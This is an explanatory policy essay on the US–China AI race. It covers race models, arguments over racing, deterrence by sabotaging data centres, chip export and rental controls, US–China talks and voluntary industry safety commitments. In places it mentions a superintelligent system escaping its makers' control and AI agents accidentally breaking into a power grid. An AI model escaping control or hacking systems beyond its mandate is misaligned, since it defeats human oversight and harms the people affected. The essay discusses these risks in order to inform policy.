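The team with the highest score builds its AI first. The AI then works with probability s, the winner's level of precaution, and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity. At e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill, μ, determines how much skill can count relative to precautions. If μ is 2, the most skilled team can be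 two points ahead on skill, while a team that drops all precautions gains only one point.

Each team picks the safety level that serves it best, given what the others pick. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the result is:

chance of disaster = 1 − μ ÷ (e × n)

or zero if μ is at least e × n. A team that cuts its precautions slightly becomes a little more likely to win, which is worth more to it the more it dislikes its rivals. The cost is a higher chance of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. With many teams those cases are rare, so each team has little to lose by taking risks.

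Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
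| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity never makes the race safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous. The one exception is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. A larger field can then be slightly safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats many others. Information about capability also raises the danger, because teams can then judge when a risk is worth taking. The race is always safest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. But when skill matters little and enmity is low, knowing every team's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own.

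The result that matters most for the United States and China is the one for full information:

leader's safety = lead over the second team ÷ enmity

In the model, a leader takes every precaution when it is far enough ahead and almost none when it is barely ahead. Both sides of the dispute can cite this result, one to argue for protecting the American lead and the other for reducing hostility, since a larger lead and less hostility both make the leader more careful. Published estimates suggest that the real contest is closer to the case of a narrow lead, although they measure the lead in months and the model does not.

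### When regulating a race helps

Armstrong and colleagues' model has no regulator. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, ask when enforcing safety would leave the racers better off. In their model, a careless team works faster than a safe one and saves the cost of precautions, but it may suffer a setback that wipes out its gains. Teams gradually copy whichever behaviour has worked best.

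Suppose the final prize is close and outweighs everything a team could earn on the way. A careless team works 1.5 times as fast and has a 60 percent risk of a setback. On a scale where the prize at normal speed is worth 1:

- Two safe teams share the prize and get 0.5 each.
- A careless team facing a safe one gets 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, and the safe one gets almost nothing.
- Two careless teams get 1.5 × 0.4 ÷ 2 = 0.3 each.

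Each team does better by being careless, whatever the other does, yet two careless teams do worse than two safe ones, so enforcing safety would help both. This holds only when the level of risk is between two boundaries, which Han and colleagues derive as 1 − 1 ÷ speed and 1 − 1 ÷ (3 × speed). At a speed of 1.5, the boundaries are 33 and 78 percent.

| Risk of a setback | What the teams do | What would be best for them | Effect of enforcing safety |
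|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Race carelessly | Race carelessly | Harmful |
| 33–78% | Race carelessly | Be safe | Helpful |
| Above 78% | Be safe | Be safe | Little or none |

With more teams, the middle zone grows and the zone in which teams are safe by choice disappears. If the prize is far off, teams depend on what they earn along the way, and at fairly low risks they may instead be more cautious than is good for them. Han and colleagues recommend less monitoring in that case. A regulator therefore has to know whether the race is nearly over, and AI experts disagree about that.

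The model is a limited guide for legislators in two ways. First, it measures welfare by the average payoff of the racers, which leaves out harm to anyone else. Including that harm would lower the 33 percent boundary and make regulation worthwhile at smaller risks. Second, it assumes a regulator with authority over every racer. An American law can stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta from cutting corners to beat one another, but it can't do the same for DeepSeek. The competition argument concerns only the race between countries, and a law that did nothing about China could still make the race among American companies safer.

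### A worked example with two states

The following game is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Two states each choose to be careful or fast. The chance of disaster is 5 percent if both are careful, 15 percent if one is fast and 30 percent if both are. If there is no disaster, a state that is fast alone wins 70 percent of the time, and otherwise the chances are even. Winning is worth 1, a disaster 0 and the rival's victory r. The first state can expect:

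| First state, rival | Expected value | If r = 0 | If r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, careful | 0.95 × (0.5 + 0.5r) | 0.475 | 0.760 |
| Fast, careful | 0.85 × (0.7 + 0.3r) | 0.595 | 0.748 |
| Careful, fast | 0.85 × (0.3 + 0.7r) | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| Fast, fast | 0.70 × (0.5 + 0.5r) | 0.350 | 0.560 |

At r = 0, where a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster, a state does better by moving fast, whether its rival is careful (0.595 versus 0.475) or fast (0.350 versus 0.255). But if both move fast, each gets 0.350 instead of the 0.475 it would get if both were careful, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. At r = 0.6, a state does better by being careful, whether its rival is careful (0.760 versus 0.748) or fast (0.612 versus 0.560), so neither needs to trust the other to choose care.

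The two columns differ only in how bad it would be for the rival to win. Care becomes the better choice once r exceeds about 0.39 against a fast rival, or about 0.55 against a careful one. Setting r to 0.6 is equivalent to scoring a rival's victory as 0, winning as +1 and a disaster as −1.5. So a state that would gain nothing from a rival's victory should still be careful if a disaster would be one and a half times as bad as winning would be good.

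The answer also depends on how much danger the second racer adds. If the chance of disaster with two fast states were 20 percent instead of 30, a state facing a fast rival at r = 0.6 would do better to be fast too (0.640 against 0.612), but it would still do better to be careful if its rival were careful. Each state should then match the other, and the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do. The argument that America must race because China is racing holds only in a game of this kind, or in one where r is low.

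*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), presents a more elaborate game of the same type. Two states choose whether to race to superintelligence or pause. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure loosely based on surveys of AI researchers, and one state may be ahead of the other. When the states are close together and see little harm in losing control, both race. When they see enough harm in it, both pause out of self-interest. Between these extremes, either both states would pause if they trusted each other, or the leader pauses while the follower races to catch up. American opponents of a pause fear this last outcome, and the model shows that it is possible. But in this model a state that pauses takes no risk at all, which no real rule could guarantee.

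Few bills would make a country choose between being careful and being fast. In the invented game, suppose both states are fast and an American rule cuts the chance of disaster from 30 to 29 percent. If the rule also lowers America's chance of winning from 50 to 49.5 percent, it is worth having even at r = 0, where a Chinese victory is as bad as a disaster, because the expected value rises from 0.350 to 0.351. If the rule lowers America's chance of winning to 49 percent, it isn't worth having at r = 0, where the expected value falls to 0.348, but it is at r = 0.6, where the value rises from 0.560 to 0.565. So even someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be as bad as a disaster should accept a rule that adds enough safety and causes little delay.

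### What state investment changes

A government that invests in AI can speed up its developers, look more hostile to the rival country, or bring its developers under one authority. Each affects safety differently.

Suppose Chinese state money raises China's chance of winning by ten percentage points in every row of the worked example. With both states careful and r = 0.6, America's expected value falls from 0.760 to 0.722. Care is still the better choice, by 0.722 to 0.714 against a careful China and by 0.578 to 0.532 against a fast one, because the subsidy lowers America's chances without making speed any more useful. If investment instead made speed more decisive, so that a lone fast state won 90 percent of the time rather than 70, speed would be the better choice at r = 0.6 whatever the rival did. An advocate of deregulation therefore has to show that China's spending increases what America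 gains by going fast, not just that China spends a great deal.

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams have less reason to take care. With full information, the higher score always wins, so the leader can't let the second team overtake it. If rival investment halves the lead, the leader's safety also halves. American investment can raise safety by extending the lead, as long as it doesn't raise hostility as much. Which model fits better depends on whether the finish would be close and whether both sides would know it.

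How hostile a government's AI spending looks to its rivals depends partly on what it pays for. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, China and Russia would rationally see an American project to build it as a threat to their existence. The paper distinguishes such a project from the broader aim of staying ahead in technology, which need not include a race to superintelligence. By this reasoning, grants for science or chip factories should alarm Beijing less than the "Manhattan Project-like program" that a congressional commission recommended in 2024. Names may matter too, such as "AI Arsenal", which the Pentagon has called its planned data centres.

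Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging groups to merge, which reduces the number of competing teams. In the first column of their table, going from five hostile teams to two lowers the chance of disaster from 60 percent to zero. But a single national project would give a few people enormous power. State support in 2026 was spread too widely to reduce the number of teams in either country. A safety law can provide part of the benefit without a merger, because it sets the same minimum for every developer it covers.

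### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the most influential argument for racing in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he wrote that once AI was doing the research, "a lead of mere months could be decisive". He expected the leader to soon have weapons that could destroy a rival's forces, including its nuclear deterrent, without heavy losses. He concluded that America had to stay ahead, because China might build superintelligence first and its government could use it to make its rule permanent.

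He also argues that a lead helps safety, because the leader can give up part of that lead to make its systems safe, an option that a country with no lead would not have. Rendall and colleagues quote his claim that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". This is close to the full-information result above, in which a large lead makes the leader careful.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the assumptions behind arguments for racing before criticising them. These arguments assume that AGI is feasible soon, that controlling it would give a "decisive strategic advantage", or enough power to dominate the world, that it matters a great deal who has that advantage, and that some other country is racing or likely to race. The paper adds reasons for haste that would appeal even to a cautious person: benefits such as cures for diseases would arrive sooner, safety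 researchers learn more from advanced models than from weak ones, and more capable AI could do some of the safety research itself.

By this definition, a country is racing only if its main aim in AI is to reach AGI before others do. Such a country would try to slow its rivals and avoid rules that might slow its own developers. Opposing a badly drafted licensing bill isn't racing in this sense.

### The case against, and the replies

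**Racing adds dangers that technical safety work can't remove.** Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe: a system pursues goals its makers didn't intend, someone misuses a system that follows instructions, a country starts a war to stop a rival's project, a series of shocks breaks down society, or people gradually hand over power to AI. Making AI do what its designers want deals with only the first. Preventing the others also requires laws, institutions and agreements, which take time that a race doesn't allow.

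One objection to American restraint is that if China races anyway, most of the danger exists whatever America does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say whether a country should race if its rival is certain to. They answer that no rival is certain to race, and that American restraint would make a race less likely. Their answer is reasonable unless evidence emerges that China is racing to build superintelligence.

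**A safety test is useful only if the developer can stop.** Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that compares the level of capability a developer can handle safely with the level it has reached. Tests can warn the developer when it is about to exceed the safe level, but the warning does little good if competition prevents it from stopping. Speed also matters, because if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to examine the models at each level before stronger ones replace them.

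Advocates of racing reply that researchers need stronger models to make progress. That is a fair argument against a long halt at a level where little is left to learn, but a poor one against pausing after a test has found a fault, since the developer already has the model it needs to study. OpenAI paused for this reason in 2026 when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which suggests that competition hadn't yet made restraint impossible for a leading American company.

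**Winning may not bring decisive power.** A very advanced system might defeat a rival that has only today's AI, but not one whose AI is slightly weaker. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a leader could get far enough ahead. Like Abiri, they expect copying and theft to help rivals catch up. On a five-level security scale, AI companies generally rate two or three, and only the top level would keep out the best-resourced states.

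Advocates of racing reply that rapid self-improvement would widen even a small lead, but whether the winner could keep control remains unresolved. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's table of payoffs initially gives 4 for racing against a restrained rival and 3 for mutual restraint. Their doubts lower the 4 to 3, so racing is no longer better than restraint when the rival holds back, though it still would be at 3.5. They say that only the ranking of the payoffs matters, but that ranking depends on how much their doubts should lower the 4.

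**The assumptions behind racing also make it dangerous.** Katzke and Futerman accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would defeat any army and that states act rationally to survive. They argue that a rival would then have good reason to attack the project before it succeeded. Advocates of racing assume that states understand the stakes, and a project of that size would be hard to hide, so ignorance is unlikely to prevent an attack. A rival wouldn't attack if it expected to win the race itself, but then an American victory would be uncertain. Even if the project survived, a system able to defeat a superpower's army could escape control and threaten its own country. If the government kept control, the few people in charge would have so much power that democracy might not last.

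Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to race. This is the version of the worked example in which each state should match the other's choice.

Rendall and colleagues, who include Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, share the worry about war but are less sure that a rival would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States starting a war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless research. They think the risk would rise sharply if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself, or if a race worsened a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

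The argument in *The Manhattan Trap* works well against people who believe that superintelligence will give a decisive advantage to the country that has it, but it is weak against a senator who wants American companies to sell more AI than Chinese ones. Competing for sales doesn't give anyone a reason to bomb a data centre.

**No one has promised to use the lead for safety.** Aschenbrenner assumed that America would use its lead to set up a safety regime. Rendall and colleagues object that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would do what humans want. They also doubt that America could reach superintelligence first and then intimidate China into accepting its terms without a war.

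A defender can reply that a later government might act differently, and could do so only if it still had a lead. But that government would need a way to make companies slow down or stop, since each would still have American competitors to worry about. A law is the most direct way to give it that power. So anyone who values the lead because it would allow a slowdown for safety has a reason to support some safety legislation before the lead is needed, even if they oppose rules that would use up much of it now.

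### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, joined Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the National Security Commission on AI, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI, in proposing an alternative to an AI race. They called it mutually assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction. Each power would threaten to disable any rival project that came close to superintelligence. A power would begin with covert sabotage, then use open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort. If every government expected its rivals to disable its project, none would gain by starting one.

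Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang share some of the racers' fears, but in a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues, they warn that officials who see defeat as intolerable may accept "a double-digit risk of losing control". In the worked example, those officials would set r close to zero. Deterrence is meant to stop the race even if they keep that view.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the idea deserves study but raise several problems:

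- Cyberattacks may not do enough damage. Few have had severe effects even in wars between countries with strong cyber forces, and important AI projects would probably have better defences. Missiles would then be the only credible threat.
- A government could mistake an ordinary data centre for a hidden superintelligence project and attack it.
- Every power has to believe in the threat and understand which projects would trigger it. One that didn't could provoke an attack by accident.
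- Better algorithms and chips will eventually make huge data centres unnecessary, and small projects are harder to find.

Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that sabotage would cost less and fail less often than other ways of protecting a country, including a massive investment in racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that a race could also lead to nuclear war, and can't say which carries the greater risk. They think the main benefit of deterrence, if it held for some years, would be to give safety researchers and governments more time.

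Deterrence would also weaken the competition argument where it is strongest, in the race to superintelligence. If China would disable any American project that got close, a company would gain nothing from lighter rules that let it get close a few months sooner. Countries would still compete to sell and use less powerful systems, and a rule that slowed those would hurt a country's competitiveness as much as before.

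## Ways to regulate while a rival competes

A government that wants both safe AI and a lead over its rival can choose among several kinds of measures. They differ mainly in which country they slow down.

| Measure | Effect on American developers | Effect on Chinese developers | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security, incident reporting and testing during development | Small delay | Less to steal | Congress or a state legislature |
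| Conditions on public money and contracts | Depends on the condition | None | An agency and the company that wants its support |
| Export controls | Little delay, but chipmakers lose sales | Less computing power | The Commerce Department or Congress, with help abroad |
| Limits on both countries | Delay | Delay | Washington and Beijing |
| Voluntary commitments | As much delay as the companies choose | None | The companies |

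### Duties that protect the lead

A thief who copies a model's weights (its trained parameters) gets the result of the whole training run. A legal duty to protect the weights can therefore preserve some of a country's lead, even if it also slows development. Suppose a rival has a 10 percent chance each year of stealing the best American model, and a theft would erase a seven-month lead. The expected loss is 0.7 months a year. A duty that halves the risk saves 0.35 months a year, which is more time than it takes if it slows development by less than about 3 percent (0.35 ÷ 12). The probabilities are invented, and the thief wouldn't learn from a stolen model how to build the next one, but the calculation shows why security is the easiest duty to defend against the competition argument.

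A duty to guard a model's weights would require companies to limit who can copy them, keep them on machines that release data slowly, and have outside experts try to break in. If the experts keep succeeding, the duty isn't working. A worse sign would be a company first learning of a theft from an intelligence agency. Guarding the weights does little against distillation, because a copier can collect the model's answers through ordinary customer accounts and train another model on them.

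President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put an export control on the weights of advanced models. The Commerce Department never enforced the rule and formally dropped the control in November 2026, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. Spies would have ignored the control, but it gave companies a legal reason to track where their weights went.

Incident reporting takes little time and helps other developers avoid the same failure. In November 2026, House members from both parties founded an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to investigate AI malfunctions and advise Congress on how to respond. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the caucus will rely on its members' contacts in industry, government and intelligence. A legal duty to report incidents would make Congress less dependent on those contacts.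 The duty would fail if companies defined "incident" so narrowly that nothing qualified. The clearest sign of this would be a serious accident that officials learned about from the press.

A company can test a model during development by checking it at fixed points in training instead of waiting until the end. But an early version may lack abilities that later training adds, so some tests still have to come last. The schedule is wrong if those last tests often find dangers that the earlier ones missed, and the tests are probably too easy if they never change a company's plans. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Such a system gives officials practice, but a company in a hurry can skip it.

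### Conditions on public money and contracts

The government can require a company to meet a safety standard before it gets a loan, a lease on federal land or a contract. Companies can turn the offer down, so these conditions should meet less resistance than a rule that applies to every company, and an agency can often impose them without a new law.

A small example is a Commerce Department rule from November 2026 that requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia and four other countries. Chips for American companies are exempt if the companies meet reporting requirements, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The exemption gets these companies their chips sooner while letting the government learn where the chips went.

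A developer has little reason to accept a condition on government support if complying would cost more than the support is worth. The Pentagon's 2025 contracts with frontier developers were worth up to $200 million each. Suppose a developer earns $2.5 billion a month, and meeting a contract's conditions would delay a new model by a month and cost it a tenth of that, or $250 million. It would give up the contract rather than accept the delay. Land, power connections and export licences give the government more leverage, because a developer can't easily get them elsewhere.

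Conditions can also work against regulation. The AI Action Plan's request that agencies weigh a state's regulatory climate, for example, discourages states from passing safety laws. Even a well-meant condition fails if officials waive it to get a project they badly want. Legislators can watch for this by requiring agencies to publish every waiver.

### When the state is customer, owner and regulator

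A government that buys AI wants to use it freely, so its interests as a customer can conflict with safety limits. The clearest case is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but the company refused to let the armed forces use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February, Pentagon officials threatened to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary could use for sabotage or spying. They also threatened to force the company to cooperate by invoking the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct private industry.

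After Anthropic held to its limits, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon applied the label. The company sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it heard the case.

The Pentagon had a reasonable argument that it should decide, since an elected government answers to voters for how it fights and a commander can't stop an operation to ask a supplier for permission. Anthropic could answer that a seller may set its terms and that the Pentagon was free to buy from someone else. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because one treated the company as a danger to the armed forces and the other treated it as indispensable to them. In making them, the Pentagon was a customer threatening to use the state's coercive powers to win a contract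 dispute. A developer that has seen this may hesitate to set its own limits, or to report a fault to a government that is also its customer. Congress could settle who decides by writing the limits on surveillance and weapons into law, so that neither the Pentagon nor a company has to set them in a contract.

The government also has a financial conflict of interest. Besides its stake in Intel, it negotiated a 25 percent share of the revenue from certain Nvidia chips sold to China, while its Commerce Department decides who may buy them. If the 879,000 chips the department had approved by May 2026 had sold for an assumed $25,000 each, and the fee applied to all of them, the Treasury would have received about $5.5 billion. An official weighing the military risk of a sale would also know how much revenue the government would lose by blocking it.

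In November, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a customer under investigation for possibly passing chips to China. Lau and colleagues report that Trump and Vice President Vance pressed Nvidia's directors to reinstate him, and the board did so 11 days after he left. Whether or not that decision was right, a president who helps choose a company's chief executive will struggle to look impartial when regulating its exports.

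Critics of strict regulation also dislike this kind of discretion. In the R Street Institute's *Washington's strategy to fight the threat of Chinese AI* (2026), the institute's Adam Thierer complains of "very arbitrary ad hoc governance" and says Congress gives no guidance in law. Congress could reduce the conflict of interest by giving safety decisions to an agency that neither buys AI nor holds shares in AI companies, and by requiring that agency to publish its criteria. A regulator whose decisions keep changing after private meetings is probably not independent in practice.

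### Selling chips to China

Safety rules at home slow American developers a little, while export controls slow Chinese ones. If a rule slows America by 2 percent and controls slow China by 5 percent, the lead grows by about 0.36 months a year (3 percent of 12 months). The controls give America more time to spend on safety, but the rule still makes the lead smaller than it would be with the controls alone.

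American policy on chip exports to China has changed several times. From October 2022 a company needed a licence to ship the most advanced chips there and could expect a refusal. In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, Nvidia's second most powerful AI chip. He argued that this would reduce demand for Chinese chips and help American firms stay ahead, according to Newsmax's *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025). Senator Elizabeth Warren said that allowing the sales "risks turbo-charging" China's bid for technological and military dominance. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began judging licence applications case by case.

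By May, companies had applied to send 3.4 million chips to China and the department had approved 879,000 of them, about a quarter. The chips were Nvidia's H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for BYD, all of which the Pentagon has listed as Chinese military companies. Together, these four companies account for 31 percent of the approved chips.

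None of the approved H200 chips had shipped by May. In July, a Commerce official told Congress that very few had shipped, and Nvidia says it has since stopped sending them to China. A legislator should treat approved chips like capital that investors have promised to a guidance fund, because neither helps a developer until it arrives. The approvals were still a large risk. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that China had computing power equal to about 2 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so delivering every approved chip would have increased that total by more than 40%.

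### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips could still rent them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) traces this loophole to an October 2023 Commerce Department rule, which banned exports to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. The rule didn't specify whether the ban covered a Malaysian data centre that rented computing time to a Chinese company. Demand for chips then rose in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand.

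The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of the gap. Its main parts work as follows.

1. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips.
2. Linked data centres count together, and so does access through a middleman.
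3. The exporter has to keep records of how the data centre checks who owns its customers. If the data centre won't provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before going ahead.
4. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence, which means until 17 February 2027.
5. Chips used for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products or videos, are exempt.

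The limit is low for training. If each chip does 400 trillion useful calculations a second, 750 of them would take more than ten years to reach the 10²⁶ calculations at which most of SB 53's duties begin. A company could rent just under the limit in many unlinked data centres, but training one model across them would be difficult. Running a finished model for customers is easier to split among data centres, so the rule probably restricts training more than everyday use. A company that both recommends videos and trains chatbots may also be tempted to mislabel its rented chips to claim the exemption for recommender systems.

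Chips already installed abroad can need a new authorisation when a data centre starts using them for large Chinese customers, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* is therefore too harsh when it objects that the rule covers only the hardware and not its rental. The harder problem is finding out what a foreign company does with chips it already has.

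The rule may also be hard to defend in court. The Commerce Department used to advise that renting out computing power fell outside its export rules, and it supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it authority over such rentals. It now claims that the 2023 rule banned them all along. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes both the earlier advice and the apparent belief that a new law was necessary. A data centre that challenges the rule could cite the department's earlier position as evidence. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it by the beginning of December.

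The revised AI OVERWATCH bill goes further and would permanently ban companies from selling China the best chips or renting it time on them. House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, which was still unfinished in early December, according to Lau and colleagues. Writing a ban into law would remove the discretion that produced the H200 approvals and the conflict of interest that came with taking a share of the sales. It would also leave the president less to offer in negotiations with Beijing.

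### Whether controls speed up China's self-reliance

Chinese officials say publicly that export controls only make China develop its own chips faster. The argument is worth taking seriously because a Chinese chipmaker with no foreign competition at home has guaranteed customers, whose orders pay for better factories. If the controls gave China an independent chip industry five years sooner, they would have delayed China by a few years but permanently ended American leverage.

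One reply is that China was already trying to become self-reliant, since the Big Fund predates the 2022 controls by eight years. Chinese chipmakers also lack lithography machines and working chips rather than customers, so extra orders don't fix their shortages. The Hindustan Times reports that analysts in China privately admit the country's AI companies would suffer greatly without American chips, and self-reliance in a few years may be too late.

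That reply is convincing for the next few years but less so after that. The H200 episode can't settle the matter, because too few chips arrived to affect demand for Chinese ones. Better evidence would be a rapid rise in the number of usable chips Chinese factories produce, or foreign customers choosing those chips when American ones are available.

In 2025, John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House's China committee, proposed a compromise. The limit on chip exports would stay just above the best chip that China can make in large numbers, and would rise as Chinese chips improve. American firms could then compete for Chinese customers without selling them chips much better than those they could get at home. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* (2025) reports his figures, which show that China was expected to produce about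 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips that year, while American companies planned to install more than 14 million AI processors. A moving limit depends on good intelligence about Chinese factories, because overestimating their output would let better chips through.

Controls also risk retaliation from China, which supplies minerals that American manufacturers need, including gallium and germanium. Its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures after the November rule, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Controls can also fail unnoticed while the law looks strict. A growing share of smuggled chips would show this, as would Chinese models that keep closing the gap even though their developers officially have no access to the hardware.

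### Limits that both countries accept

If both countries slow down together, neither loses ground to the other. In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed on a regular dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts of the agreement. Both describe the dialogue as a way to exchange views on risks and benefits, and neither mentions any limits.

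The incident channel could be useful even so. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid by accident, Beijing might take it for an attack, and Washington would need a quick way to explain. But the two sides haven't said publicly what counts as an incident or who would answer a call. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu asking whether a stolen model or a market crash would qualify. If one government learned of an incident from the news and not through the channel, that would be an early sign that the channel was failing.

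The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. Human involvement could then become a formality, for example if an officer approves a hundred targets an hour.

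Neither government seems close to accepting more. Kyle Chan told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The November chip rule came out three days before the Shenzhen meeting, which shows how export controls and talks interfere with each other. Controls give Washington something to bargain with, but they also persuade Beijing that America wants to hold it back.

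American companies have proposed to start with measures among themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic set out three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. He committed Anthropic to the first, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, according to the news agency ANI. A few days later, Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, ETV Bharat reported.

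The first step takes little time and could begin at once. The second is harder, because an agreement among competitors to slow releases may break antitrust law, and because a company that stays out gains customers from those that join. Congress could solve both problems by permitting the coordination and setting the pace for everyone. It would still have to decide how much of America's lead to give up. A two-month pause by American companies would cut a seven-month lead to five months if China kept going, but leave it unchanged if China paused too. America could therefore offer a short pause first and extend it only if China also paused, provided it could tell whether China had done so.

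### What an inspector could check

Breaches of some promises to slow down would be much easier to see than breaches of others. The ratings in this table are based on what outsiders could observe under each promise, and nobody has tested them.

| Promise | What an outsider could check | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the size of data centres | Satellite images, electricity use, chip imports | Good for large sites |
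| Report serious incidents | Victims may notice an attack that nobody reported | Fair |
| Test models before release | Others can test a published model themselves | Fair |
| Pause large training runs | Records from the chips, or inspectors on site | Poor without access |
| Stop AI from improving itself | Inspectors inside the company | Poor without access |
| Keep humans in military decisions | Almost nothing, since the same system can run with or without an operator | Very poor |

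The agreement that Bessent described in Shenzhen is in the last row. A limit on something countable would be easier to enforce, and some of the tools for enforcing one are being developed for other reasons. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud companies to verify where its chips are. An inspector could use both kinds of record.

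They would miss chips that China makes itself. Also, if about a third of China's computing power came from smuggled chips, an honest declaration to American inspectors would mean admitting to smuggling. Washington might have to promise not to punish past smuggling to get an accurate count, and Congress would find that hard to accept.

### Voluntary commitments

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of its text. Each company promises four layers of control:

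- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and stop them from hacking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent board members that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The accord creates no new legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It doesn't name a common auditor or testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). Each company can therefore choose its own.

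Speed is the best argument for such an arrangement. Six rivals agreed to outside audits on a single day, while Congress had not passed a law requiring them. Companies can also change their methods as the technology changes, and none has to wait for an official's permission to release a model. But without a penalty, a company is most likely to break its promise when it has the most to gain, for instance when a competitor is about to release a better model. The accord also doesn't bind developers that haven't signed it.

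Administration officials met the companies on 3 December and set deadlines, listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December the companies are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how they will put the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for the controls, and they "will aim" to have the board committee review their compliance. On this schedule, a company may hire its auditor a month before it has the standards the auditor is supposed to check.

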